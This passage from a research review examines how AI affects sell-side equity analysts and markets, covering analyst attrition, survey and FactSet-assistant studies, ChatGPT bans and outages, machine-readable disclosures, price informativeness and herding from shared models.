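| Stop covering a company | 4.8% | +0.5 points |
| Start covering a company | About 25% | −1.9 points |

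The effect in the first row raises an analyst's chance of leaving within a year from about 15% to about 17%. Leaving here means no longer publishing forecasts as a sell-side analyst, so it includes moves to investment funds. Grennan and Michaely looked up about 25 leavers a year on LinkedIn and found that those who had covered more high-AI companies were more likely to take jobs outside research, such as investor relations.

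The most accurate analysts were 60% more likely to leave when AI competition rose. The paper gives their usual rate of leaving as 0.7% a quarter in one place and 0.073% in another. Even at the higher rate, the increase is about 0.4 percentage points, less than the 0.6 points for analysts in general. The 60% increase is therefore large only relative to their very low usual rate of leaving.

Analysts whom clients had voted "All-stars" in the magazine *Institutional Investor* were no more likely to leave. In the magazine's surveys, clients rank industry knowledge, responsiveness and access to management among an analyst's most important qualities, and earnings estimates and stock selection among the least important. Popularity with clients seems to have protected analysts' jobs better than accuracy did.

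The analysts who stayed attended about 25% more meetings with managers and investors when AI competition was higher. On earnings calls they asked more questions overall, but fewer about sales and profits and more about things that are hard to measure, such as brand strength. A larger share of their forecasts was also short-term, which fits the shift that Dessaint and colleagues found.

The effect of AI competition on analysts' accuracy is unsettled. The 2021 version of Grennan and Michaely's paper found that it made forecasts more accurate and less biased, but an earlier draft, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, found larger errors and more bias. The paper also claims that analysts' pay fell, but Grennan and Michaely did not observe pay. They inferred the fall from weaker share price reactions to analysts' recommendations.

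Social media posts are also a rough stand-in for AI. They measure public attention, which can reduce the value of an analyst's work even when no software is involved. Grennan and Michaely got similar results when they instead counted automated downloads of company filings. The paper discloses that Michaely owns shares in TipRanks and sits on its board.

In one side test, brokers that had bought AI or data companies showed the opposite pattern from the one for outside competition. This is only a correlation, but software that helps analysts may well have a different effect from software that gives clients a substitute for them.

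### How much analysts use AI

Analysts were slow to take up generative AI. For *Artificial Intelligence in the equity research industry*, Christ, Kim and Yip (2025) surveyed 190 sell-side analysts from 140 firms and interviewed more than a dozen. They report that 58% used AI at least "a little". *Generative AI for Analysts* cites the same survey as showing that 58% were reluctant to adopt generative AI, which does not match what Christ, Kim and Yip report.

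The analysts were still cautious about using AI. Their average use was 1.77 on a scale from 1 (none at all) to 5 (a great deal). If the 42% who did not use AI all scored 1, the users averaged about 2.3. They most often used it to summarize text, and fewer than 3% of respondents used AI mainly to develop independent forecasts.

| Answer | Analysts, out of 190 |
|---|---|
| Benefit: less work or lower cost | 63 |
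| Benefit: more timely analysis | 48 |
| Benefit: deeper or customized analysis | 37 |
| Benefit: more accurate forecasts | 17 |
| Concern: accuracy or bias | 105 |
| Concern: lack of expertise or support | 102 |
| Concern: security | 85 |

Only 9% of all respondents, or about 15% of those who used AI, named better accuracy as a benefit. Self-reports are weak evidence about accuracy, because an analyst can notice saving an afternoon but would need hundreds of forecasts to detect a small change in average error.

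Only 17% of respondents had received any AI training from their firm in the previous two years, and they used AI more than the others did. Firms that left decisions about AI to individual teams also tended to use it more than firms with a central group in charge. One junior analyst described to Christ and colleagues asking ChatGPT for a company's history to catch up with rivals who had covered the company for years.

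Later surveys suggest wider use of AI, though they cover more than research analysts. Knowles (2026), in *Survey finds AI core to Wall Street research workflows*, reports that 93% of 529 finance professionals were using or evaluating AI, but only 25% said their team or firm had fully integrated it. The company behind the survey, Hebbia, has a commercial interest in the results. Risk.net's *Everything, everywhere* describes a survey of banks' and brokers' trading and sales divisions in which research was the most common use of AI.

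### FactSet's AI assistant

Analysts' research reports can provide evidence of AI's effects beyond the opinions collected in surveys. On 14 December 2023, the data company FactSet launched Mercury, an assistant that answers questions in plain language from FactSet's databases and draws charts. Existing subscribers paid nothing extra. *Generative AI for Analysts*, by Xue, Zhang and Zhu, used the launch as a natural experiment.

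Xue and colleagues collected reports on US companies from January 2022 to October 2024. Because a report can cover several companies, they counted each pairing of a report and a company separately. Their final sample has 46,853 pairs from 413 analyst teams at 21 brokers. Analysts usually name the sources of their charts and tables, so Xue and colleagues could identify the reports that cited FactSet. They compared changes in these reports after the launch with changes in other reports over the same period. They controlled for permanent differences between analysts, each company's and each broker's circumstances in a given year, and the date of the report.

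An LLM, GPT-4o-mini, counted the distinct information sources, topics and analytical methods in each report.

| Count per report | Average before launch | Extra increase in reports citing FactSet |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | 19.2 | 4.9 (26%) |
| Topics | 23.7 | 5.8 (24%) |
| Methods | 8.1 | 1.7 (21%) |

The number of sources behind charts rose by 29%, a larger increase than for text or tables, which fits what Mercury does. But the counts measure variety rather than quality, so a report can cite more sources and still make a worse argument.

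Reports citing FactSet also came out faster. After the launch, their chance of appearing within three days of an earnings announcement rose by 3.3 percentage points relative to other reports. They had been 4 points less likely than others to appear that quickly before the launch, so the gain closed most of that gap.

### Richer reports, less accurate forecasts

Xue and colleagues scored each forecast against recent forecasts for the same company:

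accuracy = (median error of all analysts over the past 90 days − this analyst's error) / standard deviation of those analysts' errors.

The average score was 0.435, which is above zero because a new forecast can use more recent information than most of the forecasts it is compared with. After the launch, the scores of reports citing FactSet fell by 0.157 relative to other reports. If the median error is 20 cents and the standard deviation is 10 cents, an analyst with the average score misses by 15.7 cents, and one whose score is 0.157 lower misses by 17.2 cents. The second analyst is still more accurate than the median, but by a margin about a third smaller.

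The fall was concentrated among analysts with heavy workloads. The average team followed about 22 companies.

| Change in accuracy score after the launch | Heavier workload | Lighter workload |
|---|---|---|
| Many or few companies followed | −0.174 | +0.044 |
| Small or large team | −0.191 | −0.020 |
| Two or more companies' forecasts revised that day, or fewer | −0.205 | −0.066 |

None of the changes in the right-hand column is statistically significant. The differences between the columns are less certain than they look, because only the first is significant at the usual 5% level, and that result comes from a one-sided test, which is easier to pass.

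Xue and colleagues argue that AI makes information easier to find but leaves analysts with the same limited attention for checking it and combining it into one forecast. They found that reports citing FactSet contained more conflicting signals about earnings after the launch, and that forecasts were less accurate in reports with more conflict. But their measure of conflict rose by 0.016, and the accuracy score was 0.256 lower for each full point of conflict, so the increase in conflict accounts for only about 0.004 of the 0.157 decline in accuracy.

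To check whether the information itself had become worse, the researchers trained a random forest to predict EPS from the signals in each report, the company's past results and the recent consensus, and repeated the test on 100 random splits of the data. On average across the splits, the analysts' accuracy score fell by 0.100, while the model's rose by a statistically insignificant 0.018. The model's accuracy did not fall in the heavy-workload groups either.

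Xue and colleagues take this as evidence that the problem was the people, not the information. The test is weaker than it looks, because the forest also had the consensus and recent earnings. It could have forecast well while making little use of the report's signals, so worse signals would not have hurt its forecasts. Its accuracy may also be inflated, because it could train on later years than the ones it forecast.

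In a second test, which avoids part of this problem, signals in reports citing FactSet predicted the direction of the next year's earnings about as well after the launch as before. The margin of error is too wide to rule out that they became much worse at predicting the size of the change. Xue and colleagues also found no rise in repetitive or hard-to-read text, and accuracy fell no more in the reports that came out fastest than in the others. It is therefore unlikely that accuracy fell because analysts rushed out whatever the software produced.

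Investors responded less to these reports. Abnormal trading volume around publication was lower by 0.127% of the company's shares, or 21% of the average. Xue and colleagues suggest that investors also find the mixed signals hard to process. Less accurate forecasts could also weaken the response, as could clients getting similar material from their own AI tools.

### What a FactSet citation can show

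Xue and colleagues use FactSet citations in reports as a proxy for analysts' use of Mercury. An analyst may cite FactSet only for an ordinary share price chart, and one who cites Bloomberg may have drafted the whole report with ChatGPT. Both errors tend to shrink the estimated effect, so the researchers call their estimates conservative.

A change in who cites FactSet is a more serious concern. The share of reports citing it rose from about 25% to nearly 50% during the study, and the increase was larger among small brokers and large teams. If some analysts turned to FactSet because their broker was cutting its data budget, their accuracy might have fallen without any AI. Xue and colleagues found no similar change after the launch in reports citing other data vendors, and their main results held when they left out analysts and brokers that switched. AI-detection software also flagged more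 of the reports citing FactSet as machine-written after the launch.

It is also uncertain whether the analysts in the study had access to the AI tools. FactSet's preview programme for AI products had only a little over 50 clients by the end of its 2024 fiscal year, across banks, funds and wealth managers. The study therefore estimates the effect of relying on FactSet after it added AI, not the effect of using AI. Records of each analyst's queries would show who used the tools, but only FactSet and its clients hold them.

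### Studies that found better forecasts

Other studies have found that AI makes analysts more accurate. Shanthikumar and Yoo, in *Beyond Automation*, compared analysts at investment banks that invested more in AI with analysts at banks that invested less. Analysts at the banks that invested more published forecasts sooner after companies' annual reports, especially once those reports carried tags that software can read. Their forecasts were better and bolder, particularly where private information mattered more and was easier to get. They began covering new companies and industries and joined more earnings calls. Shanthikumar and Yoo found consistent results when they looked at Morgan Stanley's launch of AskResearchGPT, its in-house research assistant.

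*AI-powered Analysts* also reports greater accuracy at brokers with more AI. It attributes this partly to less decision fatigue, the decline in quality as an analyst makes one forecast after another. This is nearly the opposite of the FactSet result, in which analysts who revised several forecasts in a day did worse.

Italy blocked ChatGPT for about a month in spring 2023, which allowed a cleaner test. According to Christ and colleagues, Bertomeu and others (2025) found that analysts who had used ChatGPT before the ban made less accurate earnings forecasts during it.

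Xue and colleagues suggest that a general chatbot frees analysts' attention by summarizing documents and tidying prose, while an assistant connected to a large database gives them more to read. That would explain the conflicting findings, but nobody has tested both tools on the same analysts. The comparisons between brokers are also hard to interpret, because a broker that can afford to invest in AI can probably also afford better analysts and data.

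*Has Earnings Forecast Accuracy Improved in the AI Era?* (2026) covers 81,636 quarterly results from 2015 to 2025. For companies in the S&P 500, the average error of the consensus forecast fell from 0.25% of the share price in 2015–2019 to 0.22% in 2023–2025. For the smaller companies of the Russell 2000, the average error also fell because forecasters made fewer very large errors, but the median error, which better reflects the typical company, rose from 0.27% to 0.42%. These figures cannot show what AI contributed, because the sample includes only companies that were still in the indices at the end of 2025 and the economy was calmer after the pandemic.

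### Jobs and hiring to late 2026

A 2024 Citi report, cited by Christ and colleagues, estimated that analysts spend up to 30–40% of their time collecting and analysing company and industry data, and that AI could save as much as a quarter of that time. On those figures, AI would free at most about a tenth of an analyst's week. A broker that saved the full tenth could cover about 11% more companies with the same staff, or the same companies with 10% fewer analysts.

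It is hard to tell which of these options brokers have chosen, because there is no consistent public count of analysts, or of companies per analyst, at the large brokers. Grennan and Michaely found an average of 8.5 companies per analyst for 2010 to 2016. Xue and colleagues found an average of about 22 companies for teams of about three people in 2022–2024. The numbers per person are similar, but the samples are too different to show a trend.

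The clearest case of job cuts in research is at Berenberg, a German bank. Butcher (2026) reports in *A bank appears to have fired 30%+ of its London equity research* that the bank cut about 40 people in early November 2026, including roughly 30 of the 100 or so people in equity research. A spokesperson linked the changes in team structure to the bank's adoption of AI but did not confirm the numbers. Ghose (2026), in *Investment Research*, also puts the research cut at 30%. That is about three times what Citi's estimate would justify. AI has improved a great deal since 2024, so the estimate may be out of date, but Berenberg may also have had other reasons to save money.

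British employment law gave banks one reason to cut jobs before the end of 2026. The cap on compensation for unfair dismissal, now about £124,000, disappears in January 2027. Butcher reports in *Banks in London are planning rolling job cuts between now and Christmas* that lawyers told Reuters of a sharp increase in financial services job cuts before the deadline. Butcher also reports that Royal Bank of Canada cut 337 people from its capital markets business in three months, a figure that covers far more than research.

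Other large banks were cutting costs throughout their businesses. In *Only Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and Nomura didn't mention cost cuts*, Butcher lists savings programmes at UBS, HSBC and Citi, and a plan at Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs, 60% of them in support functions. None of these figures shows how many research analysts lost their jobs.

Hiring of juniors has fallen more clearly. In June 2026, Dong Jing of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, relaying a Bloomberg report, quoted a McKinsey partner who said banks were cutting their intake of junior analysts by up to two-thirds. "Analyst" is the entry-level grade throughout an investment bank, so most of these recruits would never have published an earnings forecast. Crosman (2026), in *AI is starting to replace humans in operations, analyst jobs*, reports hiring freezes in some areas as banks adopt AI. Bank of America still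 planned to hire 2,000 full-time recruits that summer while keeping its total staff flat.

The McKinsey partner did not expect banks to stop hiring graduates, because banks train their future managers on the job. Senior analysts also learn on the job, by following an industry for years, often as juniors on someone else's team. A headhunter quoted by Butcher expected AI to make research harder for juniors and easier for seniors in the coming year. If so, brokers could run short of experienced analysts later, even if their forecasts lose little accuracy now.

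Zhao Ying, also of Wallstreetcn, reported that some industry observers suspected banks of presenting ordinary cost-cutting as a result of new technology. An announcement of job cuts that mentions AI is therefore weak evidence that AI caused them. Banks could also cut jobs because of AI without saying so.

Clients' use of AI may affect analysts' work as much as brokers' software does. Axios' *How institutional investors are using AI in investment research* (2026) reports a survey by the consultancy Brunswick in which 54% of institutional investors called AI outputs an important part of their research. About four in ten trusted AI summaries of financial content as much as those written by the sell side. Clients who trust AI summaries that much have less reason to pay for an analyst's written summary of results, but may still pay to meet a company's managers.

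### Older pressures on research

Research departments were already shrinking for other reasons before generative AI. Research brought in money mainly by attracting trading commissions, so banks tend to treat it as a cost, which makes it easy to cut when commissions fall. Passive funds also reduce demand for research because they hold the shares in an index and don't need an analyst's opinion of each company. McGraw Hill's *Career Outlook for Equity Analysts* (2025) attributes job cuts and stagnant pay to regulation and passive investing as well as AI.

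The EU's MiFID II directive introduced unbundling, which gave research its own price. Many funds then bought less of it. Brokers also replaced experienced analysts with cheaper junior ones, which the industry calls "juniorization". eFinancialCareers' *How is AI changing careers in financial research?* names both trends as the industry's earlier preoccupations.

These causes are hard to separate from AI because they affect the same people at the same time. A broker whose commissions are falling has more reason both to cut analysts and to buy software that does part of their work. Researchers who simply compared brokers that adopted AI with those that did not could blame the software for job losses caused by falling commissions.

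Grennan and Michaely come closest to solving this problem. They control for lasting differences between employers and for anything that affected all analysts in a given quarter, but not for a budget cut at one bank. Using headline length helps, because a newspaper's headlines have no obvious link to a bank's budget. However, their data end in 2016, before MiFID II and today's language models, and they measure AI by counting social media posts. A similar study of the years since 2023 would need data on which analysts received which tools and when, and on what happened to those who left.

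## How did markets change as machine forecasts spread?

Investors adopted machine forecasting over about three decades. During that time trading became cheaper, index funds grew and companies moved their filings online, so comparing share prices before and after cannot isolate the effect of the forecasts. Most of the evidence comes from narrower events, such as the publication of a word list, a month-long ban or a two-hour outage, that changed what some investors could do without changing the rest of the market. For questions that these events cannot answer, researchers build artificial markets, whose results hold only under the models' assumptions.

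### How far prices correct analysts' errors

A share price's reaction to an earnings announcement gives a clue to what investors expected. Suppose the consensus is $2.20, a model that has learned from analysts' past errors forecasts $2.10, and the company reports $2.10. The price falls if investors trusted the consensus, but hardly moves if they had already allowed for the analysts' optimism.

Ham applies this idea to quarterly earnings in the draft of *Expectations Matter*. The test relates the abnormal return over the three days around each announcement to the earnings surprise, measured against both the consensus and the best machine forecast. The estimates are consistent with an investor who gives about four-fifths weight to the machine forecast and one-fifth to the consensus. In the example, that investor expects about $2.12 and sees a miss of 2 cents instead of 10.

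The weights below follow from the draft's rounded coefficients.

| Companies and period | Weight on the consensus |
|---|---|
| All companies, whole period | 21% |
| All companies, start of the period | 33% |
| All companies, end of the period (2020) | 18% |
| Institutional ownership below the median | 26% |
| Institutional ownership above the median | 5% |

Share prices adjust more fully for errors in analysts' forecasts when funds own more of the company. This pattern could arise without the funds using machine learning, because investors who simply marked down analysts' forecasts for loss-making companies would have the same effect on prices. The calculation also assumes that investors' expectations were a mixture of only the analyst and machine forecasts. The result depends on using an accurate model, too. For 83% of the machine forecasts in the draft, share prices responded less to earnings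 surprises measured against the machine forecast than to those measured against the analyst consensus.

The published paper concludes that prices largely but not fully correct the predictable errors, and that the rest of the correction can take up to nine months. There is little to correct among the largest companies, where the best machine forecast was barely more accurate than the consensus.

Several findings suggest that the advantage of machine forecasts has shrunk. The weight on the consensus fell over the sample, the best model's lead over analysts narrowed, and the trading profits from So's linear regression had mostly gone after the 2000s. But analysts still make predictable errors. Swedroe's *When Analysts Get It Wrong* describes a newer measure that estimates the predictable part of these errors from 70 public facts about each company, using only data from before each forecast.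 Swedroe treats this predictability as a sign of market inefficiency. However, errors can stay predictable after investors have learned to discount them, so they can persist even as trading profits shrink.

### Companies that write for machines

Companies also responded to the machines. Cao and Jiang, who built the "AI analyst" for share prices, studied this with two other researchers in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (2023). They had to find out who was reading company filings. Until mid-2017 the SEC published a log of every download of a filing, with the internet address that requested it. The researchers counted an address as a machine if it downloaded filings from more than 50 companies in one day.

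According to the 2022 draft, machine downloads of annual and quarterly reports rose from about 361,000 in 2003 to 165 million in 2016, or from 39% to 78% of all downloads. Five of the ten heaviest downloaders were quantitative hedge funds, including Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma. A machine may download a report without analysing it, so the count is an upper limit on machine reading. Cao and colleagues estimated how many machine downloads a company could expect for its next report by averaging the machine downloads of its reports over the previous four quarters.

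They then scored how easily software could process each report. The score combines five features:

- how easily a program can separate tables from text
- how easily it can extract numbers
- whether tables have proper headings and separators
- whether the report is complete without outside exhibits
- how far it keeps to standard characters

Companies that expected more machine readers scored higher for machine readability. A typical rise in expected machine downloads went with a rise of 0.18 to 0.24 standard deviations in the score, while downloads by people had no clear link to it. Some of the improvement was required by the SEC, which phased in machine-readable accounts between 2009 and 2011. Controls for each year remove only the part of that change that affected all companies equally.

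The evidence on wording is stronger. Researchers used to measure the tone of a report by counting words that a general Harvard dictionary lists as negative. In 2011 Loughran and McDonald published a dictionary for finance, having found that almost three-quarters of the Harvard dictionary's negative words, such as "liability", are not usually negative in a financial report. Investment firms and academics soon built the new dictionary into their software. If companies were writing for that software, those with many machine readers should have started to avoid the new dictionary's negative words after 2011, but not the Harvard dictionary's.

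After 2011, a typical rise in expected machine downloads was associated with a further fall in companies' use of negative words from the new list, of 0.09 to 0.11 words per 100 from an average of 1.63. Use of the Harvard words did not fall. Before 2011, companies with many machine readers and those with few had followed similar trends. The words that companies dropped most often included "restructuring", "termination", "restatement" and "declined".

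The effect is small, about one word in a thousand. Companies also had less bad news to report as they recovered from the financial crisis, although the result held when Cao and colleagues controlled for restatements, restructurings and CEO dismissals. The dictionary had circulated as a working paper since 2009, so its effect could have begun before 2011.

The pattern across companies is consistent with managers cutting the negative words deliberately. The cuts were larger at companies about to raise outside money, which gain most from a good impression, and smaller in industries with a high risk of lawsuits, where a misleading report costs more. After Google published BERT in 2018, a language model that judges whole sentences rather than counting words, companies whose shareholders were better equipped with AI reduced the share of sentences that BERT classes as negative. Managers may adapt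 their voices too. In recordings of 43,462 conference calls, managers at companies with more machine readers sounded more positive, even after allowing for the earnings surprise.

This matters for any forecast based on company documents. For example, the AI analyst for share prices used the tone of filings, and a model trained on older filings would mistake carefully chosen words for good news. Cao and colleagues found that tone measured with the 2011 list predicted share returns less well after the list was published, though they add that published trading signals often weaken anyway once investors start to use them. Companies now also write with AI. CommPro's *How Disclosure Language Influences Retail Investor Attention* reports that up to 4.5% of the new text in company disclosures in 2024 came from generative AI, and that nearly 60% of investor-relations staff used AI in their work.

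Machine reading also changed trading in the minutes after a filing. When expected machine downloads were higher, the first profitable trade came 13 to 22 seconds sooner. The bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which investors can buy and sell a share, also widened more, by about 19% of the median spread but only 3% of the average. Dealers usually widen the spread when they suspect that the other trader knows more than they do, so faster reading by some investors can make trading more expensive for the others.

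### When ChatGPT was unavailable

Generative AI spread so quickly that researchers learned most from periods when investors lost access to it. Italy's ban on ChatGPT began on 31 March 2023, according to Mirova's *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared Italian analysts with foreign analysts who covered the same companies, and so had the same company news, but were not subject to the ban.

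Software that detects AI-written text indicated that the Italian analysts used AI less during the ban. They also issued fewer earnings forecasts than the foreign analysts. The effects were larger for analysts whose earlier reports looked AI-assisted and for those with a technical background. Forecasts became less accurate, and analysts relied more on industry-wide information.

Share prices also reacted more strongly to earnings announcements, as one would expect if prices had absorbed less of the news in advance. Spreads widened too, and according to a draft by Bertomeu and colleagues, they widened most for companies with few analysts, few institutional shareholders and few foreign investors. Those companies had fewer people outside Italy who could do the work that the ban had interrupted.

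The ban affected companies as well as analysts and investors. Mirova reports that Italian companies more exposed to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7% during the ban, which suggests that investors expected it to harm those companies' businesses. Greater uncertainty about the companies' value could have widened spreads even if analysts had worked as before. The comparison between Italian and foreign analysts avoids this problem because both groups covered the same companies.

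In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) studied shorter interruptions. ChatGPT had eight major outages during US trading hours between February and August 2023, according to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*. They lasted from about 18 minutes to four hours, and trading volume fell by roughly 10% of its average level. The fall was larger for companies with fresh news and for those with more institutional owners who trade often. Volume began to drop about 30 minutes into an outage, so investors were probably using ChatGPT to analyse news rather than to place orders.

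During the outages, each trade moved prices less and returns varied less. Cheng and colleagues take this to mean that better-informed investors were trading less. They also found that trading assisted by generative AI made prices more informative in the long run. However, eight outages are a small sample, and a 10% fall seems large for a product only a few months old.

Other studies of outages also find that investors depended on these tools. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) reports that trading by individual investors fell by 5.6% during ChatGPT outages. *AIDA* (2026) compares 5,868 outages at 30 AI providers with trading on two cryptocurrency networks. During outages, traders launched less new trading code, while bots already running carried on. Crypto markets differ from share markets, but the result fits the 30-minute delay, because an outage disrupts the preparation of new trades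 without affecting existing automation.

The Italian and American results seem to conflict. Losing ChatGPT widened spreads in Italy, which suggests that information became more unequal, but reduced the price impact of trades in the United States, which suggests that it became less unequal. The results may differ because of who lost the tool and for how long. A two-hour outage stops the quickest investors from using an advantage over everyone else, while a month-long ban also reduces the supply of analysts' forecasts, on which less informed investors depend. *Generative AI and Asset Management* also reports mixed effects from hedge funds' use of generative AI, which made prices more efficient but at first made information more unequal.

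### How better analysis can hide private news

These studies measure how quickly or how well prices reflect information, but not where the information comes from. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) separates two sources. For example, one investor might visit a supplier and learn that orders are unexpectedly strong, while another uses AI to find a pattern in public reports. Both may trade profitably and move the price, but only the first adds a fact that was not already public.

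In Shimao's model, every investor sees the same public record and also has an imperfect private clue. Better AI gets more out of the public record. For a given price, the amount by which an investor's position changes when the clue changes is

β / (γ × v),

where β is the weight the clue gets in the forecast, v is the uncertainty that remains afterwards and γ is the investor's caution about risk. Better public analysis lowers β, because it leaves less for the clue to explain. It also lowers v, which encourages larger positions, so the two effects oppose each other.

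They can balance out, as in this invented example. The clue has a noise variance of 100 squared cents, and unforeseeable events add another 100. Better AI halves the uncertainty that public data leave about the company's underlying earnings.

| | Weaker AI | Better AI |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty left by public data (squared cents) | 100 | 50 |
| Weight on the clue, β | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Uncertainty after using the clue, v | 150 | 133 |
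| Trading response to the clue (weaker AI = 100) | 100 | 75 |

The investor with better AI forecasts more accurately but trades a quarter less on the clue. If no unforeseeable events remained, the gain in accuracy and the fall in β would cancel exactly, and better AI would not change the response to the clue. Shimao proves that, under the model's assumptions, the fall in β outweighs the gain in accuracy whenever the clues concern what drives the payoff and better AI improves the forecast from public data.

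When investors make smaller trades on private information, prices reveal less of it, and random buying and selling hides it more easily. Shimao measures this effect by the price's precision, meaning how clearly the price separates private news from unrelated trading. In Shimao's calculated market, precision falls from 2.47 to 2.26 when advanced AI arrives and to 2.07 once investors retrain their models on the changed prices, a total drop of 16%. In one example, much of the second drop comes from investors who never bought the better AI but refitted their old models to prices that other investors' AI had changed.

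As advanced AI spreads, market prices become more useful to people with weak tools, because prices contain analysis those people could not have done themselves. In the calculated market, the information that the price adds beyond advanced analysis falls by about 13%, while the information a less capable observer gains from it rises by about 36%. In simulated markets with trained neural networks, the price's improvement to forecasts shrank by 6.8% for advanced analysis and grew by 12.4% for less capable observers. An investor in these simulated markets also gained 44% less from better AI once other investors had widely adopted it.

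Shimao also looked for the pattern in real data by forecasting US companies' quarterly earnings relative to analysts' earlier forecasts. Over 58,807 company-quarters outside the training data, adding the current share price, the company's market value and the latest monthly return cut the squared error by 0.60% for a simple model and 0.14% for a richer one. The simple model's larger gain supports the idea that good public analysis leaves less to learn from a price, but both gains are tiny. Because both models used the same historical prices, the test cannot show that prices became less informative as AI spread.

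In another test, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol received anonymous financial accounts for 50 company-quarters and an invented private estimate of the next earnings surprise. When the models also had past share returns, GPT-6.1 Sol changed its forecast about 6% less than GPT-5.2 did in response to the estimate. But both models responded more to the estimate when they had the returns, although extra public data should have made private information matter less. The models also only made forecasts and did not trade.

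Ham's draft measures the value analysts add by how much their forecasts, used as inputs, reduce the error of the best model that forecasts EPS directly. Up to 2020, that value was steady or slightly rising. If machines had crowded out private research on a large scale, it should have fallen. This is only a partial check, because the draft covers analysts' forecasts rather than investors' trades, and its sample ends before LLMs became common.

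### Large companies and the next few quarters

*Does Artificial Intelligence Make Financial Markets More Informative?* (Hombert 2021) describes a method Bai, Philippon and Savov use to measure how informative share prices are. They forecast future earnings from companies' accounts, then add the current share price and see how much more of the variation in earnings the forecast explains. By that measure, US share prices became more informative over five decades. The rise began long before investors widely used algorithms, so AI cannot have started it.

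Farboodi, Matray, Veldkamp and Venkateswaran found that prices became more informative for large companies but less informative for companies outside the S&P 500. They argue that large companies generate more data, through more business activity and longer records, and that investors put more of their processing capacity into those companies because AI works best where data are plentiful.

Ham's draft reports that when companies began to tag their accounts so that software could read them, the value that analysts added to the best model fell for larger companies, probably because investors' machines were now processing more of the same information. Analysts had added more after companies began filing reports electronically in 1993, by 0.17% of the share price for the largest fifth of companies and 0.64% for the smallest. Easier access to documents seems to have helped them.

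Machine forecasts improve most on analysts' forecasts for small companies, while price data suggest that those companies gained least from the spread of data processing. One reason may be that a model needs little data to correct analysts' habitual optimism about a small company, but much more to find something new about it. Investors also gain less from the correction if they can't buy many shares without moving the price.

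A similar divide appears between near-term and long-term earnings. In *AI Adoption, Mutual Fund Short-Termism, and Real Investment*, Huang and You (2026) followed US mutual funds from 2010 to 2023 and counted a fund as AI-driven from the quarter in which it first hired a manager with AI expertise. Annual turnover at these funds then rose from about 60% to 81% of the portfolio, while similar funds without AI showed no significant change. The AI funds' trades also predicted earnings one to four quarters ahead better than before, and earnings nine to twelve quarters ahead worse.

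The result held when Huang and You looked only at shares that a fund owned both before and after the change, so the funds had not simply switched to companies with predictable short-term earnings. Share prices also became more informative about near-term earnings and less informative about distant earnings at companies with more AI-driven owners. This was true even when a company gained an AI-driven owner only because an existing shareholder adopted AI. Companies with more AI-driven owners also adjusted their investment less in response to their share price, which is consistent with managers learning less from that price.

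Dessaint and colleagues found the same shift towards the short term in analysts' forecasts after social media data became available. The explanation may be similar, since AI learns most easily from frequent data and a fund can profit from next quarter's earnings within weeks. But a fund that hires an AI specialist may also be changing its strategy in other ways. Huang and You tried to rule this out by using funds' distance from centres of AI talent and studying the arrival of satellite data. Most of their sample predates ChatGPT, so the results offer little evidence about language models.

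None of these measures of price informativeness separates new facts from better analysis of old ones. Stock prices of large companies could have become better predictors of earnings because traders' software reads public data more thoroughly, even if investors uncovered less private news than before.

### Do shared models produce shared errors?

If many forecasters use the same model, their errors may move together and stop cancelling out. Suppose ten analysts each have a noise variance of 64 squared cents, and the correlation between any two analysts' noise is c. The noise variance of their average is

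64 × (c + (1 − c) / 10).

With independent noise (c = 0), the consensus has a noise variance of 6.4. If a common model raises the correlation to 0.5, the variance rises to 35.2, more than five times as much, even though each analyst is as accurate as before. Investors who treat agreement among the analysts as a sign of reliability will also trust the consensus more, because correlated forecasts agree more closely.

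Analysts' and machine forecasts of both EPS and share prices have drawn closer together. This is weak evidence of herding, because forecasts that all become more accurate must converge on the same result. Frank and colleagues measured an overreaction among technically trained analysts that looks more like a shared error, but other analysts moved almost as far in the same direction.

He argues that generative AI makes individual investors herd. They trade less during ChatGPT outages, which shows that many of them rely on it. Herding requires that reliance, but the reliance doesn't prove that they herd. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) adds a reason for concern. It simulated markets in which every trader was a language model, and changing the prompts changed how the whole market behaved. Real investors write their own prompts and see different information, so their trades should be less alike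 than those of the simulated traders.

Some evidence also suggests that AI makes forecasters more independent. During Italy's ban on ChatGPT, analysts relied more on industry-wide information, which suggests that ChatGPT had been helping them find company-specific facts. Forecasts based on such facts have less in common than forecasts based on an industry's general prospects. Shanthikumar and Yoo also found that analysts at banks that invested more in AI made bolder forecasts. Models can disagree widely too, as ChatGPT and DeepSeek did about Chinese companies' earnings, although several American models made similar errors when forecasting the stock market.

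AI's effect on markets may depend as much on the setting as on the model. Peng and co-authors studied AI-written posts from 2022 to 2024 on Seeking Alpha, an investment site with editors, and on WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum. On Seeking Alpha, writers used AI to overcome gaps in information, and their posts helped prices reflect news. On WallStreetBets, users turned to AI when individual investors were already buying heavily, and the posts amplified trading that had little to do with companies' prospects.

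## Does the earnings record apply to other expert forecasters?

Simple formulas predicted as well as psychologists and doctors decades before machine learning challenged stock analysts. By late 2026, AI systems also matched professional forecasters on questions about world events. AI systems still trail experts at judging research proposals, where no later result shows who was right. How far the earnings record applies to a profession depends mainly on how often its members learn whether they were right.

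### Clinicians and formulas

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether experts or formulas are better at predicting what will happen to a person, such as whether a patient will respond to treatment or a prisoner will break parole. He found about 20 studies that compared the two. In all but one, the formula did at least as well as the expert.

Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) covers 136 studies that compare the clinical method, in which a person weighs the facts by judgment, with the mechanical method, in which a fixed procedure such as an equation does so. The mechanical method was almost always equal or better.

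*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) found that mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average than clinicians' predictions. Mechanical predictions were substantially better in 33–47% of the studies and clinicians' in 6–16%, depending on the analysis. Roughly half the studies were close to ties. Clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview.

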